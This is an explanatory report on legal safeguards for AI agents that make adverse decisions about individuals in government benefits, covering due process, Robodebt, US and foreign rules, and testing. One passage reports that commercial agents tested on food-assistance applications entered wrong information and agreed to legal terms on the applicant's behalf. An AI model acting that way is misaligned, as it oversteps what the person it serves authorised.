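# Safeguards for AI agents that make consequential decisions about individuals inside government

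## What AI agents decide in government, and the rights they meet

Government agencies decide case by case who gets unemployment pay, food assistance or public health insurance, who may hold a security clearance, and whom to investigate for fraud. US agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), and many of those decisions are late or wrong. Agencies have used software for parts of this work for decades. The newest kind is the AI agent, a system built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching records, reading documents, and drafting or issuing a decision.

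Adverse decisions matter most here. These refuse, reduce or end something a person has or has asked for, or accuse the person of something. An agency may make them quickly and in bulk, but it must follow fair procedure even when it hands the work to an AI agent.

### Rules programs, risk scores and agents

A rules program applies conditions written in advance. For example, it might refuse a claimant who did not earn enough last year and move anyone else on to the next question. The same facts always give the same answer, and a programmer can trace which condition produced it. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that by May 2024 forty-eight states could decide applications for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in real time. In twenty-eight of them, software did most of this work.

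Fixed rules go wrong when someone codes them badly or feeds in bad data, and the error is then the same for everyone in the same position. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes one such failure, in which Michigan refused Medicaid to Marie Noon, an eligible former bank manager, because of an error in its benefits system, and took months to reverse the mistake. Even when a decision is traceable, the agency may not have anyone who has traced it. The lawyer Kevin De Liban sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut people's hours of home care. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), he recalls that for over a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

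A risk score is a statistical estimate of how closely a new case resembles past cases that ended a certain way. Developers produce it with a model trained on cases whose outcomes they know. Wisconsin used one to clear a backlog of unemployment claims during the pandemic. Its model gave each stalled claim a "confidence score", released some for payment and left the rest to staff. A model trained on old decisions picks up whatever adjudicators tended to do, including their errors, and Ho and colleagues report that the state's auditors projected weekly error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%. So an official can't have been quite right to claim that the AI had taught itself all the state's eligibility rules from four million old claims and had made no mistakes. Wisconsin used the tool in the safer direction, and officials stressed that they denied no one because of a score. A score comes without a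 legal reason, so a person who gets one doesn't learn which condition they failed.

An agent works with ordinary language, and nobody sets all of its steps in advance. It can read a rambling letter from an employer, notice that a pay stub is missing, retrieve it and write up a result. It may also run a rules program for the arithmetic or use a risk score, so one case can involve all three kinds of software. Because of this flexibility, the same file may produce different results on two runs. An early misreading also affects every later step, and the final decision reads fluently whether or not it is correct.

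Propel, a benefits technology company, tested leading commercial agents by having them apply for food assistance. Its *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* reports that the agents found the right program, uploaded documents and caught discrepancies in the application, but also entered wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the applicant's behalf. These agents were working for applicants, but an agency's agent needs much the same skills.

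### Eligibility and trustworthiness

An eligibility decision determines whether a person meets the legal conditions for a benefit, service or status. In unemployment insurance, for example, the two main conditions are that the claimant earned enough over a set period and left the job through no fault of their own. Either can be hard to establish, but both are questions of fact, and the claimant can submit documents as evidence.

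A trustworthiness decision judges a person's honesty, loyalty or likely conduct, which documents such as pay stubs cannot prove. Examples include fraud scoring, security clearance and border vetting.

An agency can easily move from judging people's eligibility to judging their trustworthiness without noticing. When software finds that two income figures don't match, the eligibility question is which figure is right. Treating the mismatch as evidence of lying makes it a judgment about trustworthiness. Michigan's unemployment agency did this from 2013 with a system called MiDAS, which flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93% of them.

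Michigan's health department now uses an AI case reader on applications for SNAP, the federal food assistance program. The tool's stated purpose is to catch payment errors, which are mostly unintentional. But the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that it lets staff "target the ones that are most likely for fraud".

### What agencies use in 2026

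Several states use AI to check food assistance cases for mistakes. Unemployment agencies use it to search policy manuals, to help collect facts and, in Nevada, to draft rulings on appeals. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the trial use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but only a clinician can refuse one. The Defense Department's vetting agency runs automated record checks on people who hold security clearances and passes the alerts to staff.

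Most of these systems are not agents. The Medicare software screens and recommends, while the clearance checks and food assistance tools flag cases. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a *Newsweek* survey by Blake, describes Michigan's case reader, which combines AI with fixed indicators, and a Nevada system that gives potential errors a risk score so that workers know which cases to open first. West Virginia has bought the same system as Nevada, and Florida has set aside $4 million for something similar. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that staff make the decisions.

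States are rushing because payment errors will cost them money. Under the tax and spending law of 2025, most states whose payment error rate reaches 6% will have to cover between 5% and 15% of food benefits, and the national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, so a state can lower its rate while more eligible families go without benefits. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than nine dollars a case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union asked in August 2026 for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and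 those from second-language speakers.

Other tools only answer staff questions. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) describes one that saves Ohio's adjudicators from searching a 470-page manual. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes a similar tool for food assistance caseworkers, which explains policy with cited sources and leaves eligibility decisions to the caseworker. According to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?*, New Hampshire has been testing an assistant that gathers better information at the start of a claim.

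Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals reviews everything from an appeal hearing, looks up the relevant law and writes a ruling. That makes it an agent, but it must stop for a signature from the referee, the state employee who hears the appeal. The fullest account is The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026). Officials expected a draft to take five minutes and human checking another ten to thirty, compared with ten minutes to several hours without the tool. The contract with Google required that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents; the agency's director said that staff had fixed both problems. The agency, Nevada DETR, had already claimed turnaround cuts of up to 75% in an award entry, *Transforming Public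 Service* (2025), but the launch was still weeks away in March 2026, so that figure deserves little weight.

A vendor called Promise advertises an agent that handles a whole aid application in under two minutes while staff check its results, though this is the company's own description of its product. Still, several state governments plan to move from generative AI to agents, according to their technology officers' association, cited in PYMNTS's *States Test AI Agents to Speed Up Government Services*.

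### The legal minimum

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which means fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare. It held that New York City could not cut off a recipient's payments until it had offered a hearing, because an eligible person who loses their only income may have nothing to live on while the city corrects its mistake. The hearing can be less formal than a trial, but the recipient must get notice with reasons and be able to speak in person and question the witnesses against them. An impartial official must then decide based on the evidence and explain the result.

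Six years later the Court asked for less. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned disability benefits, and the Court allowed the government to stop payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards. To get there it set out the test that courts still use, which weighs three things:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it wrongly, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk;
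- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard.

The Court thought a wrongful cutoff of disability benefits would do less harm than a wrongful cutoff of welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. It also thought a wrongful cutoff was less likely, because the evidence was mostly medical reports.

One can read the test as rough arithmetic, though courts seldom put in numbers. Suppose a phone call to the claimant costs the agency $15, and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $4,000 before an appeal corrects it. The call is worth making if it prevents more than about one wrongful refusal in every 270 cases. An agent changes this calculation by making it cheap to read the file, so the human's time becomes most of the cost. The calculation also needs an error rate. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency cannot weigh its tool's errors if it has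 never measured them, so adopting AI without evaluation likely violates due process. Courts have not gone that far. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued long ago that fairness involves more than accuracy, and a person may reasonably want a hearing even from an agency that is usually right.

All of this is useless to someone who never learns of the decision or can't understand it. Contestability is the practical ability to find out about a decision, challenge it and have it changed if it is wrong. It depends on the notice, the message that tells a person what the agency decided, why, and how to object. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* treats contestability as a constitutional requirement across much of government, because the Supreme Court has long required notice that gives people a real opportunity to object.

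*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same right. But a federal statute requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. Neither *Goldberg* nor *Mathews* requires a human to make the initial decision. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, told States Newsroom that the Constitution entitles them to human review "at some point". Under MiDAS, people got that review only on appeal, and by then nobody could explain what the system had done.

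Other legal systems offer similar protections. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to hear a person before acting against them and to give reasons. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, and requires safeguards where it permits them. The UK loosened its version in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. UK courts can also strike down unlawful, irrational or unfair decisions on judicial review. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Baker* (1999) that fairness can require written reasons when a decision matters greatly to the person. Because the European rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, agencies have a reason to add an official's signature at the end of an automated process. US due process has no such threshold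 and requires a fair procedure whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### An invented claim, step by step

Joan Pruitt and the state she lives in are invented. She worked nights at a nursing home that repeatedly left her alone with forty residents. She complained to her supervisor twice, then quit on March 6. State law denies unemployment benefits to people who quit without good cause, but unsafe conditions that the worker reported count as good cause. Pruitt is therefore entitled to about $400 a week. She files on March 9, and the state's AI agent takes her claim.

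1. The agent matches her identity against state records. Pruitt married last year, and her older wages are under the name Hale. A failed match could split her into two people, or mark her as an impostor, which turns a clerical problem into an accusation.
2. It fetches her wage records. If one employer filed late, a quarter of her earnings is missing and she seems to have earned too little. Correct figures can mislead too: MiDAS averaged people's income instead of looking at individual paychecks, and so created discrepancies that were not there.
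3. It reads the employer's letter. On page one the manager writes that Pruitt "resigned without notice". On page two the manager mentions her complaints about staffing. An agent that skips page two, as Nevada's tool skipped documents in testing, loses the fact that decides the case.
4. It applies the rule. The agent may use a superseded version, or stop at "people who quit get nothing" and miss the exception. When Ho and colleagues put questions to Indiana's generative chatbot, it did well on nuanced eligibility questions and badly on timing and calculation, so the errors need not fall where a lawyer would expect them.
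5. It drafts the decision. The employer's version can harden into a finding here, and the stated reason may not be the one that actually drove the result.
6. It sends the notice. The address may be old. Or the letter arrives and gives the reason as "voluntary quit", with no mention of good cause, so Pruitt has no idea that her complaints would have won the case.

Small error rates add up over a chain like this. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all six right about 89% of the time, just short of the standard in Nevada's contract.

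On March 10 the agent refuses the claim. No one has asked Pruitt why she quit. A human adjudicator who spotted the conflict between her account and her employer's would have had to go back to one or both of them with questions, which Magesh and colleagues found to be among the slowest and most tedious parts of the job.

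## Settling what the agent may lawfully decide

Joan Pruitt's state should have settled whether its agent could refuse claims before she filed hers. An agency can give an agent one of four roles: gather evidence, recommend a result to an official, grant claims and pass the rest to staff, or both grant and refuse claims. Each successive role saves more staff time and needs firmer legal authority.

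### Four possible roles

Gathering evidence needs the least authority, because an agency that may lawfully look at a record can usually have software fetch it. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the federal agency that oversees food assistance, gives several examples, including a New Mexico bot that copies information from hospitals into case files and creates a task for a caseworker. Gathering evidence can still decide a case, because an official who sees only the first page of the letter from Pruitt's employer will refuse her in good faith.

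An agent that recommends a result saves the official from working through the whole file. The agency needs no new power for this as long as the official really makes the decision, but whether the official does so is usually the first legal problem.

The argument for a grant-only agent is that its mistakes do less harm, because a wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home, while a wrongful grant costs the treasury money. A wrongful grant can still hurt the claimant, who may later have to repay it when the agency recovers overpayments. Claimants whose claims the agent doesn't grant also have to wait for an official, who may well guess that the agent didn't grant them. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico already use a similar arrangement in SNAP. Their software processes a household's periodic report when nothing has changed and sends every other report to a worker.

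Letting the agent refuse saves the most work, and a quick refusal at least lets the person appeal sooner. But a refusal is an adverse decision, so the agency should be able to point to a law that allows a machine to make it. Some legislatures have passed such laws. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for running it. Australia's social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to decide. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. Under the German rule, a program could refuse a claimant whose wages fell short of a fixed minimum, but it could not decide whether Pruitt had good cause to quit, because that requires judgment.

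Legal permission to use a computer is separate from legal permission to apply the rule programmed into it. Australia's government was allowed to use the computer but had no legal authority to apply the rule.

### Robodebt: automation without a legal basis

Robodebt, as the Australian press called it, was a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Its software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with income records from the tax office. Centrelink had made such comparisons for years. They turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. In July 2016 the government began to automate the work, with much less human checking, and the new system could send 20,000 notices a week.

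Centrelink calculates each fortnight's benefit from what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. The software therefore divided the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each. This is accurate for someone who earns a steady wage all year, but people on unemployment benefits seldom do.

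Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 that fortnight.

| Period | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on real earnings | Benefit due on the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
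| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No claim | No claim |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$175 |

Centrelink correctly paid the worker A$600 each fortnight. The averaged figure implies a payment of only A$175, because half of the A$850 in income above the threshold comes off the benefit. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all, and the worker owes none of it. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because averaging moves income from fortnights when the worker wasn't claiming, where it doesn't affect the benefit, into fortnights when they were.

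People could clear themselves by producing payslips, but some of the alleged debts went back further than the tax office tells Australians to keep records. If someone didn't reply, the government used the average. It also added a 10% fee to many of the debts.

Under the statute, a debt existed only if the person had been overpaid given what they earned in the relevant fortnights, which an annual average could not prove. Deanna Amato, who had received a demand for about A$2,750 and lost a tax refund to it, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in *Amato v Commonwealth*. The government conceded before trial, and in November 2019 the court declared by consent that the demand was invalid. The government then stopped raising debts on averages alone, and in May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 of them.

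Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of the class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, in June 2021 and called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in public administration. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay what it had collected, drop the rest and add A$112 million in compensation.

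A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but that the proposal had gone to Cabinet without that warning. It also heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Members of the class went back to court with the Commission's evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

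Robodebt used no language model, and its software did the division correctly every time, so testing the code for bugs would have found nothing wrong. A lawyer found the fault by checking the statute, two years before the scheme began in full. With an agent, the fault could be harder to find because nobody has to write the shortcut down. An agent that is missing some pay stubs might average the ones it has because that seems sensible. The agency therefore has to settle which decisions the agent may make, which inferences the law allows it to draw in making them, and what it must do when the evidence for an inference is missing.

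### When a machine's output counts as the decision

Many agencies will say that their agent only recommends decisions. Courts have examined such claims in different ways, and an Australian tax case shows that the results can be odd.

In 2014 an official at the Australian Taxation Office keyed details into a template program, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then asked for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was not a decision because there had been no such mental process. Justice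 Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now work.

Under the majority's rule, people can't rely on a favorable letter, and they may struggle to challenge an unfavorable one, because much of Australian judicial review is available only against a "decision". A legislature can prevent this by treating the program's output as the official's own decision, as Australia's social security law does. An agency that wants its agent to issue results should check that it has such a provision.

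The EU's Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant based on a score, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA reached the score and SCHUFA could say that it isn't the decision-maker. The same reasoning would apply to a contractor whose fraud score a benefits office routinely follows.

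The US federal government uses a similar idea. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's rights, safety or access to government services. The office says AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it also accepts that AI can be part of a decision process without being its principal basis, and agencies have often relied on that distinction.

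In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that most AI for evaluating job applicants isn't high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies "the decision's own justification". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that AI summaries and recommendations will "pretty logically" strongly influence who gets the job.

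OPM's reading has some support in the memorandum, but it depends on the official actually doing the review. An official who reads only the AI's summary of an application has not reviewed the data behind it. Under the *SCHUFA* approach, the summary might well count as the decision. Whether a human decides depends on what officials do with the output, so an agency can't settle the question by writing "a human decides" in a policy document.

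### What M-25-21 requires

The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. They include deciding claims for critical federal benefits, checking continued eligibility, detecting benefit fraud, screening and dismissing federal employees, and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country. For these uses an agency must:

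1. test the AI before deployment, if necessary by sending it questions and studying the answers when the vendor won't share the code;
2. complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop it and a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
3. monitor the AI for harm and for changes in performance;
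4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

This list is reasonable, but its reach is limited. The budget office wrote that it creates no rights for the public, so nobody outside government can enforce it. It binds federal agencies, so it does not cover Pruitt's claim or Michigan's case reader, which are state matters. It excludes national security systems, and the seven practices do not bind intelligence agencies. It also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Robodebt's averaging worked that way, so a federal agency could build the same thing today without following any of the seven practices.

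Pilots are exempt too, if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should follow the seven practices where practicable. The budget office set no numerical threshold for "limited", so a pilot at a large agency could still affect many people.

A chief AI officer can also waive a practice. The officer must first assess the specific system and find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency can more easily conclude that the system was never high-impact, which exempts it from all seven practices and requires only a written explanation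 from an official to the chief AI officer and a public summary.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices or switch the AI off. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, then filled in the compliance fields for the 90 still in operation. The Labor Department reported one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA's spokesperson said the proper guardrails were in place, but the agency's inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

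Some agencies took systems out of the rules by relabeling them as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Energy Department did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools. The new labels may well have been correct, since office assistants don't usually decide anything about a person. The only waiver FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Energy Department had classed as not high-impact. If almost no agencies ask for waivers, either they find the practices easy to follow or they find it easier to relabel their systems. OPM's later advice on hiring makes the second explanation more plausible.

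The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, which make some of the government's most serious decisions about individuals, were among those that had published no update. They had plenty of time, since the Biden administration had issued similar practices in March 2024.

Homeland Security has since revised its AI policy. Wilkinson reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses, one of which covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and predictions of their future behavior. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21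 formally continue to apply.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that every department has to use the new term. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches and job titles but not to legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The change of name doesn't seem to have changed the duties. In October a spokesperson for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of Homeland Security, confirmed that its use of "Super Intelligence" was subject to the existing governance and reporting requirements. An earlier order, from June 2026, also seems to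 have left the duties unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists that order's tasks, which include protecting defense and national security networks from cyberattack.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

The UK used to forbid significant decisions that were solely automated, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed that default, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An organization may now automate most such decisions if it tells the person, lets them comment, and honors their existing rights to human intervention and challenge. The older restrictions still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, so a disability claim gets more protection than a claim based on earnings. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers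 can make regulations about what that means. A British agency therefore has more freedom to let an agent refuse claims than it had two years ago.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets limits according to the stakes of the decision. It applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. It includes simple rules-based programs, so it would cover a system like Robodebt. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. This is clearer than a "principal basis" test because a department can't avoid the rules by calling its agent an assistant. The weak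 point is that the department answers the questionnaire itself. It might class the loss of $400 a week as easy to reverse because an appeal can restore the money, even though someone like Pruitt could miss rent in the meantime.

Under the EU's data protection regulation, a public body usually needs a law that authorizes a solely automated decision and protects the person affected. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems on its high-risk list, which includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers hiring and many uses in policing, migration and asylum. The duties include risk management, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, and it exempts systems used exclusively for national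 security.

A developer can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. This exemption works like the "principal basis" test, except that it excludes any agent that evaluates a person's conduct or finances.

These duties are not yet in force. The Act originally applied them from August 2, 2026, but an amendment agreed in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use before then have longer to comply, and those meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030. For now, most of the legal protection comes from the data protection rules, as the court interpreted them in *SCHUFA*.

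### Merit staffing in American benefits

The firmest limit on what an agent may decide in Pruitt's claim dates from 1939, when Congress required states to hire unemployment insurance staff on merit. Congress had created the program in 1935, and reports soon followed of late payments and of jobs going to political friends. Ho and colleagues trace how the merit-hiring rule, meant to prevent patronage, came to apply to automation.

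An "inherently governmental" task is one that only public employees may perform. In January 2021 the Labor Department put four unemployment insurance tasks in that category: advising a claimant on eligibility, analyzing facts to reach a determination, making the determination, and supervising the people who do these things. It also barred states from using automated systems to make findings of fraud or overpayment, probably in response to MiDAS. Read literally, these rules bar an agent from granting or denying claims, and perhaps from analyzing a case for an adjudicator. Wisconsin's practice of releasing claims based on a confidence score is hard to reconcile with them.

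Yet the same department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let software decide certain issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work. Under the handbook, the facts "must lead to only one conclusion"; otherwise an adjudicator has to intervene. Ho and colleagues argue that the conflicting guidance leaves states to choose between missing the deadlines for paying claims and breaking the staffing rules.

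The law on SNAP is narrower. The Food and Nutrition Service reads the statute and regulations as reserving the interview and the final eligibility decision for merit staff. States must notify it before they use bots for routine work and must get its approval before they use AI. A state that applies must explain how it will audit the software's individual actions when someone appeals, a more specific requirement than any in M-25-21. One approved bot, in Texas, comes close to refusing people. It sends a notice of adverse action to one-person households when official records show a perfect match with someone who has died.

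The Food and Nutrition Service has warned that states can lose federal reimbursement, which normally covers half of their administrative costs, if they break the staffing rule by giving reserved tasks to other workers. But the rule may be weakening. In 2024 OPM limited states to government personnel in programs like these, as NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, reminded its counties. In March 2025 OPM told states that they could choose their own staffing unless another law prevented it. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) leaves open whether the SNAP statute is such a law, and in the meantime invites states to propose trials in which other workers certify households. Although the memo is about human staff rather than software, once a contractor's employee may approve a family for food assistance, it becomes harder to argue that the law reserves this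 judgment for civil servants.

The merit-staffing rule also covers only who decides a claim, not how carefully, so a civil servant can satisfy it by approving an agent's drafts without reading them, which protects nobody. Even so, the rule would have helped Pruitt. Under the 2021 letter, only a merit-staffed employee could refuse her claim. Under the 2012 handbook, software could refuse it only if all the facts supported refusal, and page two of her employer's letter supported her claim. Under either document, the agent should have sent her file to an adjudicator on March 10.

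## Testing the agent before it handles real cases

Before Pruitt filed her claim, her state could have found the fault that made her lose it. The state only had to run the agent on a few hundred old files, some with the decisive fact on page two, and count how often the agent missed that fact. M-25-21's testing requirement doesn't apply to states, but Ho and colleagues argue that the Constitution already requires such tests.

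### The argument from due process

They reason that an agency can't weigh the risk of error, as *Mathews* requires, if it has never measured its agent's errors. They add that an agency may be acting arbitrarily, and therefore unlawfully, if it adopts AI without checking its accuracy. They also point out that federal purchasing rules already call for agencies to test what they buy.

The argument that using an untested agent is unlawful is weak, because the agent might be very accurate and a court can estimate the risk of error from other evidence. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court had figures on how often disability cutoffs were reversed on appeal, and it warned that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly imposes a binding duty to evaluate. When people accused of fraud through MiDAS sued in federal court, the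 case depended largely on the wording of the notices, and the judges paid little attention to how the state had designed and supervised the system.

A Missouri case is more encouraging for the argument. The state's understaffed food assistance agency denied applicants for missing interviews that they couldn't get through by phone to schedule. The judge ordered the agency to measure and report its call waiting times and the share of denials due to missed interviews. The problem was understaffing rather than faulty software, but a court that can order those measurements could presumably order an agency to measure an AI agent's errors.

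Some object that nobody tests the staff whom the agent would replace. Unemployment call centers, for instance, generally don't track whether their advice is correct. If only the AI has to pass a test, an agency may keep a bad manual process because that's easier. Ho and colleagues take this worry seriously, and would let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation and measure staff and software side by side where no earlier figures exist. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, would match the scrutiny to the tool's autonomy, so that software for finding documents gets a lighter check than a system that decides claims on its own. An agent that can refuse claims should get the most demanding test.

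Average accuracy also doesn't give anyone a fair hearing. If the state proved that its agent decides 97% of claims correctly, Pruitt still wouldn't know whether the agent had read page two of her employer's letter, and she wouldn't have had a chance to explain why she quit. Mashaw thought *Mathews* neglected values such as dignity, transparency and trust. Ho and colleagues want agencies to consider these too, and suggest surveying claimants about how the process treated them. Surveys are sensible, but they wouldn't give Pruitt a chance to explain herself.

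They are right, though, that individual appeals do little for the accuracy of the whole system, because each appeal corrects only the case of the person who brought it. The Court in *Mathews* also said that procedures should suit typical cases rather than rare exceptions. An agency therefore needs both a test to estimate how many people the agent will wrongly refuse and a hearing where any of them can get the refusal reversed.

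### Chatbots and the tax help line

States had advertised their benefit chatbots widely, but hardly anyone had tested them independently. Ho and colleagues searched state websites, found chatbots in 25 states, and asked each one three questions about unemployment insurance: how to file, which documents to bring, and whether someone who quits for health reasons can qualify. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did. Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer to the first question, eight to the second and six to the third. Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, didn't give a helpful answer to any of the three questions.

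Five states had chatbots that wrote their own answers with generative AI. These did much better, so the researchers gave them eleven harder questions.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The mistakes were mostly about numbers and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant must have earned 1.5 times their best quarter, but then said $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, when the threshold is $4,500. South Dakota's chatbot gave a base period (the stretch of past earnings that decides a claim) that extended beyond the unemployment itself. All five chatbots did well on eligibility. One question included the false premise that anyone who is unhappy with their boss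 can quit and still collect benefits. None of the chatbots confirmed this, and four pointed out that causes such as unsafe working conditions can matter. Pruitt should have won her claim under that rule.

Eleven questions are too few to establish an accuracy rate. These chatbots only give advice, but a person who reads that they earned too little may never file. The audit needed little more than a list of questions and the states' own handbooks, so any of these states could have done it first.

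The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done this kind of testing for decades. It began answering tax questions by phone in 1974. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, then made test calls, and 87% of the answers in their first small sample were correct. In 1987, after improving their questions and sampling, they found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed the method and built its own test-call survey, which the auditors checked and accepted. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, although callers waited longer. The IRS still reviews a random sample of recorded calls, and in 2023 about nine in ten answers on tax law were correct.

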